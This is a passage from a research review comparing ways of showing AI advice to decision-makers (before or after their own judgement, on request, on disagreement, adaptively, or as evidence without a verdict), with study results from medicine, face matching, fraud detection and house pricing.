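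Few people accepted the wrong assessment outright (15 of 76 in the AI-first group and 10 of 74 in the AI-follow group). Most of the other inaccurate answers were compromises, with 35 people in the AI-first group and 32 in the AI-follow group choosing "medium" probability of guilt. Some people in the AI-follow group had already given an accurate judgement but still moved to "medium" after the AI disagreed.

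#### The second experiment

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which came with wrong advice. Participants gave their own judgements on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Witnesses point to | AI's answer | Average rating before seeing the AI | Average rating after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Wrong | 18 | 28 |
| Guilt | Wrong | 80 | 71 |
| Innocence | Right | 19 | 17 |
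| Guilt | Right | 78 | 81 |

The two columns of ratings come from different groups. Wrong advice moved ratings by nine or ten points and right advice by only two to four, and Agudo and colleagues infer that wrong advice is more harmful than right advice is helpful. However, the wrong advice was also much further from the ratings people gave without it. If we treat "high" as 100 and "low" as 0, the group that saw the AI first moved 11% to 12% of the way towards the wrong answers and 11% to 16% of the way towards the right ones. They therefore gave wrong and right advice about the same weight, which isn't obviously excessive for an adviser that is right two times in three, although nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

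With the AI's assessment on screen, the groups were again almost equal. About 30% of the AI-first group and 31% of the AI-follow group were accurate in all three cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

### Doctors who did better in one order or the other

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies in which readers were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first. In the first study, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was 80% accurate. Each radiologist used both orders, and half of the AI's answers came with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. In the second, 44 heart specialists and trainees read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with a simulated AI that was 70% accurate. Each reader used only one order, and an explanation in words followed the AI's answer.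 In the table, each pair of figures gives less experienced readers first, then more experienced ones.

| Task and type of help | No AI | AI-follow | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, answer only | 77%, 81% | 84%, 85% | 81%, 85% |
| Knee scans, answer and heat map | 77%, 81% | 73%, 80% | 83%, 86% |
| ECGs, answer only | 45%, 66% | 63%, 68% | 83%, 82% |
| ECGs, answer and explanation | 45%, 66% | 67%, 69% | 82%, 82% |

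In the knee study, the advantage of showing the AI's answer first comes from the cases with heat maps. When radiologists saw only the AI's answer, the order made no difference for the more experienced ones, and the less experienced ones did slightly better when they answered first. This fits the calculation for the wrist. The AI was about as accurate as the radiologists, so how often they followed it should barely change their accuracy. The poor results when radiologists answered first and then saw the AI's answer with heat maps may have more to do with the maps than with the timing.

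The ECG results are much more striking, but harder to explain. Experienced readers were right 66% of the time without help, and the AI was right 70% of the time. If one group had always followed the AI and the other had always ignored it, their accuracy would have differed by only four points, but the AI-first group was 14 points more accurate. Either seeing the AI's answer first greatly helped readers tell right advice from wrong, or the AI-first group contained better readers. We can't check the second possibility, because that group never read an ECG without the AI.

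Showing the AI's answer first worked better, which Cabitza and colleagues had not expected. They suggest, but did not test, that doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's answer will defend it, while those who see the AI's answer first use it in place of a gut reaction and can then think the case through. They still recommend having doctors answer first occasionally, to check whether their skills are declining.

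In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that physicians made the best diagnoses when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis. They did less well when the advice came with the clinical information, and worst with no AI. Physicians who saw the advice after their own diagnosis were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. If showing the advice second generally caused confirmation bias, they should have gained less from such advice.

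The physicians thought aloud while they worked, which let the researchers compare their reasoning. When the physicians diagnosed before seeing the AI's answer, they examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. Thinking aloud may have encouraged this, so doctors working silently might skip the AI's reasons more often.

A study that did not vary timing supports the idea that an early answer can narrow what people take in. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on radiologists reading chest X-rays, measured how much a patient's clinical history improved their assessments with and without an AI prediction on display. The history helped less when the prediction was displayed. An unbiased reader would also rely less on the history when given a more precise reading of the image, but the decline was about 2.6 times as large as a Bayesian benchmark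 allowed. Radiologists remained active but engaged less with the history, and only the most skilled groups avoided the loss. This study comes closer than most timing experiments to showing that AI-first display causes bias, because it has a benchmark for how much influence the AI should have. The veterinary study could not have detected the same problem, because its participants received no clinical histories.

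### The newest tests

In the 2026 dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 152 participants saw the AI's answer immediately and 146 made their own prediction first. Neither group received feedback during the task. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Participants who answered first were significantly more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, with odds about 1.6 times as high (p = 0.001). The abstract understates this result by reporting only "no evidence" that answering first reduces overreliance. Participants who answered first may also have agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, but that difference was borderline (p = 0.06).

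This contradicts the idea that answering first protects people from bad advice, and it fits poorly with the idea that people cling to a recorded answer. The AI-follow group switched in 35% of disagreements, compared with about 5% in the veterinary study. The group's accuracy rose from 67% to 73% on average, the same as the AI's. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a first choice were more open to the AI's suggestion. In their 2025 experiment, however, participants who took longer over a first choice were less likely to abandon it.

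The result also depends on only four students, because the AI was wrong about the same four for every participant. Something about those cases, such as a mixed record that looks different on a second reading, could have made the AI's wrong answers unusually persuasive to people who had already studied the data. The experiment would need to be repeated with more cases that the AI gets wrong to show that AI-follow display generally increases overreliance.

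#### A language model as first or second opinion

The other recent test used a language model and much harder cases. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to receive the model's opinion before or after forming their own. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, appeared in 2026. The physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They had to list possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis and propose next steps. The physicians who graded the answers did not know which group each came from.

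The 27 physicians in the AI-first group scored 85% on average. The 43 in the AI-follow group averaged 75% before seeing the model's opinion and 82% after. The model alone scored 87%. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be chance (p = 0.22), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of AI-follow to 8 in favour of AI-first. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a smaller one that would still matter to patients.

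The AI-first group scored 8.9% better (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect treatment. This was one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory, so the result is only suggestive.

Physicians in the AI-follow group were willing to revise their first answers after seeing the model's opinion. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The 14 physicians who asked the model no further questions all changed something in their answers.

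However, the two groups did not receive the same advice. Physicians in the AI-follow group pasted their own answers into the model along with the case. The researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 AI-follow cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. Lists that the model produced without seeing any physician's answers overlapped completely with physicians' first answers in only 3% of cases.

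That effect is far larger than the one Chappidi and colleagues found when they told GPT-4o a doctor's yes-or-no judgement, perhaps because a list of possible diagnoses leaves more room to repeat the doctor's ideas. The effect may also explain part of the AI-first group's advantage, since a second opinion that repeats the physician's ideas adds little. The trial therefore compares two ways of working with a chatbot and can't isolate the effect of timing on the physician. A fairer test would withhold the physician's first answer from the model until the model had produced its own.

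### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the AI relative to the person explains some of the variation in results. In the language model and ECG experiments, where the AI was clearly better, the AI-first groups scored higher, though only the ECG difference in overall accuracy was statistically significant. In the dropout experiment, the AI was six points more accurate than the participants were on their own. If answering first changed switching by ten points, accuracy would change by only about 0.6 points. Detecting an effect that small would take thousands of participants, so finding no difference in accuracy is weak evidence about whether the order affected how much people relied on the AI.

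The share of wrong advice also matters, particularly when researchers report results separately for the cases with wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues made the AI wrong in a third of cases, while the veterinary tool misjudged about 6% of all findings but about half of those it flagged. If the extra flags that the AI-first group accepted in the veterinary study resembled the other flags, they were about as likely to be wrong as right, which is another reason why accepting them hardly changed accuracy.

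Cabitza and colleagues think that expertise could explain why their results differ from those of earlier experiments with laypeople. Doctors who read scans and ECGs have used computer aids for decades and may be better at checking a suggestion. But the physicians in Yin and colleagues' study were also experts, and they did better when they answered first. Expertise alone therefore doesn't determine which order is better, though it may matter in combination with other factors, such as how much clinical information the doctor has to work through.

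The type of answer affects how easily people can revise it. A veterinary radiologist who wanted to reconsider had to go back through 33 yes-or-no answers. A physician with a list of diagnoses could add the model's suggestion without giving up their own, and a participant rating guilt on a scale could move a few points. These differences probably help explain why revisions were rare in the veterinary study and common in the trial with the language model. A low revision rate with one type of answer is weak evidence of how often the same people would revise another type.

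Incentives were weak in several of these experiments. Participants in the dropout study received a flat £3, and physicians in the language model trial received a fixed fee. The veterinary radiologists knew that their answers would not affect any animal's treatment. People with little at stake might accept an AI's first suggestion without much thought, or keep their own first answer to avoid extra work. Low stakes could exaggerate the apparent bias in either order, and doctors responsible for real patients might not show the same difference between the two orders.

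## Advice on request, on disagreement or when a program decides

AI-first and AI-follow both show the person the AI's answer in every case. Other designs show it only when the person asks for it, when it differs from the person's initial judgement, or when software predicts that it will help. Designers hope that people will then think for themselves more often and still get help when they need it.

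### Making people think first

Many of these designs are forms of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine. Doctors often make diagnostic errors because they settle on an explanation too quickly, even when they know enough to avoid them. Cognitive forcing interrupts them at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist, a compulsory pause or a request to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and rarely examine each suggestion and its explanation.

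Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation were on screen from the start. Three other designs used cognitive forcing:

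- On demand: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Update: participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The first of these three designs is request-driven assistance, the second is AI-follow, and the third is AI-first with a delay. The main analysis pooled them. The researchers found no significant differences among the three, but each participant used only two designs, for 12 scored meals each, so the experiment could easily have missed some. The results below therefore can't show the separate effect of answering first or of asking for advice.

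| Finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and accuracy on those rose from 8% to 27%, which alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. This implies that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. When the researchers scored the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

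Participants found the cognitive forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their evidence is a correlation in which participants who trusted and liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Part of the correlation may come from differences between people, since someone who trusts the AI will probably accept more of its mistakes under any design. Average trust and liking were only slightly lower with cognitive forcing, and neither difference was significant.

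The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helped people high in this trait, which could widen the gap between the two groups. When the AI was wrong, the high group became nine points more likely to get the whole decision right, while the low group gained about three points, which could be chance. However, both groups improved significantly at finding the right ingredient, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The evidence for unequal benefits is therefore weaker than the conclusion suggests. The high group also trusted and liked the cognitive forcing designs less.

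### When people ask for advice

A request button can help only people who press it. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that when advice was available on demand, people low in need for cognition clicked to see it 21% of the time, so for many of them the button was almost the same as no advice. People high in need for cognition clicked 52% of the time.

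Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested advice on request more directly in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In three preregistered experiments, participants in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a working face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the model could be wrong but not how often. They received no feedback, and the top 10% earned a bonus.

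In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs. For half the pairs, the AI's answer was on screen from the start. For the other half, participants could press a key to see it, which they did 26.5% of the time. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high if participants had asked for its answer as when they saw it from the start, and 0.72 times as high if they had not asked. When the AI was wrong, participants did best if they had not asked. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs.

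People also followed the AI's advice more when they had asked for it. Asking may make people more receptive, but they probably asked when they were undecided, and an undecided person has good reason to follow an AI that is usually right. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask participants whether they want advice and then show it to a random half of them, whatever they answered.

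The second experiment, with 77 people, shows that a request can also signal doubt about the AI. The AI's verdict was always visible, and participants could ask for a score of how similar it had rated the two faces. They did so in 12.6% of cases, and more often when the AI was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). After asking, they followed the verdict less often and were less accurate, mainly because they rejected correct advice. Kokje and colleagues conclude that participants ask for a verdict when they are undecided and for a similarity score when they are sceptical. They call the scores detrimental, but participants probably requested them for the hardest faces, which would lower accuracy whatever effect the scores had.

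Gomez and colleagues warned that asking for support after reaching a view might be a form of confirmation bias. Neither experiment can test this, because participants did not record an initial judgement before pressing the key.

### Advice only on disagreement

The third experiment by Kokje and colleagues tested conditional advice. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs with no AI, 40 with AI-first display and 40 with conditional advice. In the conditional part, they recorded an answer, saw the AI's answer only if it differed, and then answered again. They knew this rule and that a disagreement did not necessarily mean they were wrong.

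The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened in every 1,000 decisions with conditional advice:

| Initial situation | Decisions | What participants did | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 827 | Saw no advice | 827 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 98 | 58 switched, 40 kept their answer | 58 | 40 |
| Only the person right | 56 | 9 switched, 47 kept their answer | 47 | 9 |
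| Person and AI both wrong | 19 | Saw no advice | 0 | 19 |

Participants began with 88.3% of answers right and finished with 93.17%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%. They switched to the AI's answer in 43.6% of disagreements, although the AI was right in 64% of them. Always switching would have brought them only to the AI's 92.5%. They did slightly better by switching selectively, in 59% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong general bias towards one's first answer, although participants still kept 40 wrong answers in every 1,000 decisions.

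They were also more confident when they rightly rejected the AI's advice than when they made an error, but this was not true when they rightly accepted it. Kokje and colleagues measured confidence only after disagreements under conditional advice, so their results don't show whether AI-first display produces the same pattern.

#### Mistakes that raise no alarm

Under AI-first display, participants rejected correct advice in 5.58% of all decisions and accepted wrong advice in 2.12%. With conditional advice, the figures were lower, at 4.01% and 0.9%, but they cover only advice participants saw. In another 1.92% of decisions, the participant's initial judgement matched the AI's wrong answer, so no advice appeared and the error stood. Including those cases, participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.82% of decisions, more often than under AI-first display. Overall accuracy with conditional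 advice did not differ significantly from the 92.3% under AI-first display.

Counting only displayed advice makes the comparison unfair, because the AI-first figure includes mistakes that people would have made without help. On pairs the AI misjudged, participants in the conditional part were wrong in 19 of every 75 decisions before they saw any advice, and in 28 of every 75 by the end. In the AI-first decisions, where the wrong answer was displayed immediately, they were wrong in 21 of every 75. Immediate display therefore seems to have added almost no errors on these pairs, whereas strong anchoring would have added many. However, the AI misjudged only nine of the 120 pairs, so a few unusual faces could have had a large influence.

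Conditional advice can't catch errors that the person and the AI share, because it appears only when their answers differ. The software has no access to the correct answer, so it withholds advice whether the matching answers are right or wrong. Participants knew that they would see advice only after a disagreement, so they could infer from its absence that the AI agreed with them. Although 98% of matching answers were right, this agreement gave participants no reason to recheck the 2% that were wrong.

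The person and the AI were also both wrong more often than chance would predict. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 0.9% of decisions, less than half the actual rate. Faces that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. In the running example with overlapping errors, the doctor and the program are both wrong on 10% of X-rays. With conditional advice, even a doctor who resolved every disagreement perfectly could be right only 90% of the time. Exposing the remaining errors would take someone or something that makes different mistakes, such as a second reader.

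### A language model on a click or by default

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies behavioural science to public policy, compared several ways of offering help from a language model. The experiment took place in August 2025, with 3,793 adults from the UK and the US in the final sample. One group had no AI. A second could click to chat with an assistant built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. A third received AI help by default, which in practice meant they had to send the assistant at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but BIT had instructed the model to ask questions that prompted reflection instead of giving answers.

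In the anchoring scenario, participants said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below either 100 or 50,000. BIT told them that this number was random. They then gave their own estimate. The true figure is about 9,900. BIT's regression implies roughly the following median estimates:

| Group | After seeing 100 | After seeing 50,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 590 | 24,190 | 23,600 |
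| AI on a click | 590 | 10,170 | 9,580 |
| AI by default | 8,830 | 9,670 | 840 |
| Reflective AI | 300 | 19,940 | 19,640 |

In BIT's own summary, the difference with AI by default is 2,000, still a small fraction of the difference without AI. The reflective version did not significantly reduce the effect.

Because the anchor was random, this is a clean test of anchoring on an outside number, but not of whether the AI's own answer anchors people. The default group's estimates were close to the truth after either anchor, so people probably took a nearly correct figure from the model. That would explain why questions alone helped so little. The doctor's situation in the running example is different, because the program's answer is itself the possible anchor and may be wrong.

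In other scenarios, the same default display reduced one bias and increased another. Participants chose between a hotel room they had booked for a meeting and a better, free room at a library. Without AI, they were 29 points more likely to keep the hotel if they had made a large non-refundable payment rather than a small one. With AI by default, the difference was 16 points. BIT also tested the effect of adding a "decoy" to a choice of magazine subscriptions, a print-only offer at the same price as print and online together. The decoy lowered the share choosing the cheap online subscription by about 10 points without AI and 30 points with AI by default. In BIT's user testing, the model sometimes identified the decoy as a sales trick and then recommended the option it was meant to promote.

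The effects did not carry over when BIT removed the AI and gave participants similar scenarios about sunk costs and decoys. Unequal dropout also weakens all the comparisons. The completion rate was 94% in the group without AI, 83% in the group that could click for AI, 70% in the group shown AI by default and 65% in the group given the reflective version, and those who left differed from those who stayed. BIT's worst-case calculation showed that accounting for the missing participants could substantially shrink or even reverse some effects, including those on anchoring.

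### Letting software decide when to advise

People do not always know when they need help, so some researchers have software make that choice. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, did this by estimating whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right on each case. Participants predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age and occupation. The estimate of the person's chance of being right took four steps:

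1. The person answered 20 cases without help.
2. Software turned those answers into simple if-then rules, and the person corrected any that did not match how they had decided.
3. For each new case, the software found the ten most similar past cases with known answers and applied the person's rules to them.
4. It calculated how often the rules gave the right answer, counting distant cases less.

More precisely, each past case contributes

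w × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = 2/(2 + distance)

and the estimate is the average of the ten contributions. Suppose that the rules are right on eight of the ten cases and that each is at a distance of 2, so w is 0.5. The estimated chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65%. The 0.5 at the end represents guessing, so cases that resemble the new one less pull the estimate towards 50%. For the AI's chance of being right, Ma and colleagues used its calibrated confidence, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

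In a small study, people's confidence had no reliable relationship with their accuracy, so the researchers did not simply ask people how confident they were. In a test with 30 people, the method picked the right side in 76% of the cases where only the person or only the AI was right, compared with 67% for a rule based on the AI's confidence alone.

Ma and colleagues then compared three uses of the estimates, with 289 people in the final analysis and an AI that was right 70% of the time:

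| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer and both estimates | 75.8% |
| AI-first if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise AI-follow | 76.7% |
| An explanation always, but the AI's answer only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Changing the order deliberately uses anchoring. Ma and colleagues wanted people to lean towards the AI's answer when it was probably better, and to think independently otherwise. People were significantly more accurate with this design than when they were shown the AI's answer and confidence, while the advantage of the other two designs was borderline (p = 0.078). But no group always answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the gain may have come from answering first more often rather than from choosing the right cases for it.

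When the software rated the person as more likely to be right but the AI was also right, participants who could not see the AI's answer did worse than those in the other two adaptive designs. Showing people an estimate of their own chance of being right can also mislead them. A doctor may become overconfident if the estimate is too high, or abandon a correct diagnosis if it is too low.

#### Predicting whether advice will help

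Knowing whether the person or the program is more likely to be right isn't enough to decide whether to show advice, because people may not use it well. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of showing it, which is the chance that a person errs without the advice minus the chance that they err with it. Suppose the doctor reads clear X-rays correctly 95% of the time alone and 90% with the program's answer on screen, and hard ones 55% alone and 75% with it. Showing the answer is worth minus 5 points on clear X-rays and plus 20 on hard ones, so the software should show it only on the hard ones. If the hospital limits how often the answer may appear, the best rule is to show it where the positive value is largest.

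To learn these values, the software needs past decisions on the same cases from some people who saw the advice and others who didn't. One person can't judge the same case fresh both ways, so the estimates describe an average user, and two doctors with different skills would get advice on the same X-rays. On past decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time with no advice and 76% when they always saw it. The learned rule reached about 81% by showing advice for up to 30% of emails. A simpler rule that showed advice whenever the classifier was uncertain never beat giving no advice, because advice does not always help on hard cases.

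Giacchetta and colleagues then compared the learned rule with letting people request help, in two studies with 545 participants in total. Each person judged 20 emails or noisy images, with help on at most 6 or 14 of them. For images, the help was a short list of possible labels. Accuracy on images was 80% when the software chose which ones came with help and 77% when participants chose, a significant difference. On emails it was 82% and 83%, a difference that could be due to chance.

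The software's choices may have helped less on emails because people followed unrequested advice 85% of the time, compared with 96% for advice they had asked for. Accuracy on emails would have been 85% if the AI's answer had replaced the person's whenever the software showed it. As in the face-matching experiment, people who asked for advice were probably less sure of their own answers, so the request itself may not be why they followed it more often.

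#### Choosing how much help to give

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional client. The software could give no help, an explanation without a verdict, a verdict with an explanation, or both on request. The researchers first gave 142 people varying kinds of help, then used reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions lead to the best results, to build a policy for choosing which help to give. To maximise accuracy, the policy picked the kind of help that had worked best for similar people and questions. The data contained only about 13 decisions on average for each combination of the 64 possible situations and four kinds of help.

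In experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants were more accurate with this policy than when they always saw the AI's verdict and explanation. Some groups also outperformed the AI alone. In the second experiment, for example, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI. Policies meant to teach people about exercise were less successful. They did better than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only for people low in need for cognition.

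However, the policy used information about whether the AI was right on each question. The researchers used this in place of an estimate of the AI's uncertainty, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic. The policy raised accuracy largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong. Since each question had only two possible answers, a program with that information could do better still by giving the other answer whenever the AI was wrong. The results therefore show what adaptive help might achieve with a perfect warning of AI errors, and a hospital should expect a smaller gain.

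*When not to help* (2025) simulates the effect of advice over time. In the simulation, frequent advice lowers simulated users' engagement, which makes them less likely to follow advice when they need it. A policy of giving no advice on familiar cases led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for no advice at all. The study had no human participants and assumed the drop in engagement, so it can't show that constant advice has this effect in practice.

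#### What the software must know

More selective designs need more information about the user, and each kind of information can be wrong or out of date.

| Design | What it must know about the user |
|---|---|
| Advice on request | Nothing beyond the request |
| Conditional advice | The initial judgement on the current case |
| Comparing person and AI (Ma and colleagues) | Twenty earlier answers and the rules behind them |
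| Predicting the benefit of advice (Giacchetta and colleagues) | How similar people decided with and without advice |
| Choosing the kind of help (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues) | Need for cognition, initial knowledge and earlier accuracy on the same topic |
| Timing advice by engagement (*When not to help*) | How engaged the person is and how familiar the situation is |

A doctor's skill may change within months, so software that relies on old answers could keep hiding advice that the doctor now needs, or showing advice that no longer helps. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts nine systems that learn when or how to intervene and six that follow rules or thresholds. Rules are easier to inspect but can fail when conditions change. Learned policies can adapt to individuals, but according to the review, almost none of the research addresses what such a policy should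 be allowed to do and to whom. A hospital could at least check for harm by showing the program's answer on a random sample of the X-rays where the software would have hidden it, and comparing the doctors' accuracy with and without it.

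## Help with the evidence or the steps instead of the verdict

Request buttons and conditional advice affect when people see the AI's answer. Secondary assistance leaves the answer out and supplies other information, which users have to interpret and apply themselves. Gomez and colleagues suggest in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* that this avoids anchoring. That holds only if the other information doesn't reveal the answer.

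Whether information is secondary depends on the question. A bone density estimate is secondary when the question is whether a wrist is broken, but it comes close to a verdict when the question is whether the patient has osteoporosis.

One way to check whether a display reveals the program's verdict is to show it to another doctor without the X-ray and ask what the program would answer. If the doctor can nearly always tell, the display is effectively giving a verdict.

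### Displays that can give the answer away

Suppose the program displays a 30% risk of fracture. That is well above the one-in-six threshold for treating in the running example, so the score implies that the doctor should apply a cast unless the doctor has evidence that lowers the risk. A score determines less of the decision when other factors matter too. For example, an investor who sees a predicted risk still has to weigh it against the likely return, although the score can anchor the investor's own estimate of the risk.

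Whether highlighting reveals a verdict depends on what the program highlights. Outlining the same bones in every image gives no information about a fracture. But if the program marks only suspected cracks, a mark means "fracture" and an unmarked image means "no fracture". When the program is wrong, the unmarked image may do more harm because it gives the doctor no particular place to check.

A list of possible diagnoses can narrow the choice without settling it, but only if there are more than two options. For a yes-or-no question, the list either gives one answer, which is a verdict, or gives both, which adds no information. Even a longer list leaves some diagnoses out, and a doctor who trusts it may never consider them. The order of the list, or any probabilities beside it, can also make one diagnosis seem more likely than the others.

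Information that passes the check can still influence a decision at several points. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians thought aloud while using an AI interface. They used its information to interpret measurements, assess the patient's overall state, and form and evaluate treatment plans. A misleading cue at the start could affect every later step, even if the AI never proposes a treatment.

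### Miller's evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a more ambitious design called evaluative AI. The person suggests a hypothesis, and the system gives evidence for and against it. The person can then examine other hypotheses, compare any two, and decide. Miller intends this for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make rarely enough to have time to explore.

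In Miller's example, a skin lesion could belong to any of seven categories, and the system highlights three as plausible. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the system lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change).

Miller expects this to reduce fixation, which means looking for evidence for one hypothesis without considering others. The system gives no recommendation for people to fixate on. They should also be less likely to defend their own first idea, because the system shows them the evidence against it.

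People can start with an opinion under this design. Miller cites a 2003 study by J. W. Rudolph of anaesthesiology residents. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The residents who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If this holds more widely, failing to test a first answer is a bigger problem than having one.

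Highlighting plausible options can still amount to recommending one. Miller warns that people may fixate on the most likely option if they see probabilities, and suggests hiding them and highlighting every option that is nearly as likely as the top one. But when the AI rates one option as far more likely than the rest, only that option is highlighted. If it gives melanoma a probability of 95%, for example, the doctor sees a single highlighted diagnosis.

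Confirmation bias could also return when users choose which hypotheses to check. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, notes that users often begin with an assumption about their symptoms. Someone who suspects a sprain can look up the evidence on sprains, find some in favour and stop. They may dismiss the evidence against a sprain and never learn that the same swelling fits a fracture equally well.

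Miller suggests a feature in which a person picks out evidence for a hypothesis, and the system responds with other hypotheses that the same evidence supports and the strongest evidence against the original one. This would make one-sided search harder, but it would also give the AI more control over which alternatives people consider.

### Evidence about house prices

*From Evidence to Decision* tests a version of evaluative AI based on the weight of evidence, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and the weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added. Suppose the program gives "fracture" a weight of +1.4 for a dark line, +0.7 for swelling and −1.1 for smooth edges. The total is +1.0, which multiplies the odds of a fracture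 by 2.7. If half of all X-rays show a fracture, this raises the chance of one from 50% to 73%. A doctor can therefore work out the program's verdict by adding the three weights, even if the program doesn't show it.

In the main experiment, 302 people from the US, the UK and Australia judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six facts such as age and location. They divided 100 points among the three price ranges according to how likely they thought each was. Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence, but not the prediction or which price range the evidence concerned. The evaluative group saw no prediction but could view the evidence for and against every range.

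| | Prediction and evidence | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence on every range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the study | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Matched the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Differed from the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the probabilities people gave and the correct answers. The evaluative group scored significantly better than both other groups and took about as long. Their answers matched the model's less often than those of people who saw the prediction, and the gap was larger when the model was wrong (21 percentage points) than when it was right (7 points).

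This result depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the rates in the table stay the same and everyone who avoids a wrong prediction picks the right range, the evaluative design produces more right answers only when the AI is wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. The experiment also had no group without AI. People who ignored the evidence would still match right predictions more often than wrong ones, because their own answers are sometimes right.

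People still looked for the prediction when it was hidden. The instructions for the group with unlabelled evidence included a worked example of deducing the hidden prediction from the evidence and using it as the answer.

#### When the evidence is wrong

The researchers asked another 95 people to explain their choices in writing. Those who could view evidence on every range mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups. For one house, all the evidence on "medium" was positive and the evidence on "high" was strongly negative. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high. This shows that an AI can mislead people without stating a verdict, though their mistake need not be a bias, since following strong evidence is usually sensible.

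The same risk exists in the paper's other test, on skin cancer. According to its online supplement, *Domain 2*, participants diagnosed skin images with a recommendation-driven and a hypothesis-driven interface, then discussed both in interviews. One of the seven features the system used as evidence was "Lines (Hair)", so participants had to consider whether the evidence concerned the lesion. The tutorial, *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, told them they did not need to view all seven hypotheses. They had to assign a likelihood to each one, but could enter zero without looking at the evidence.

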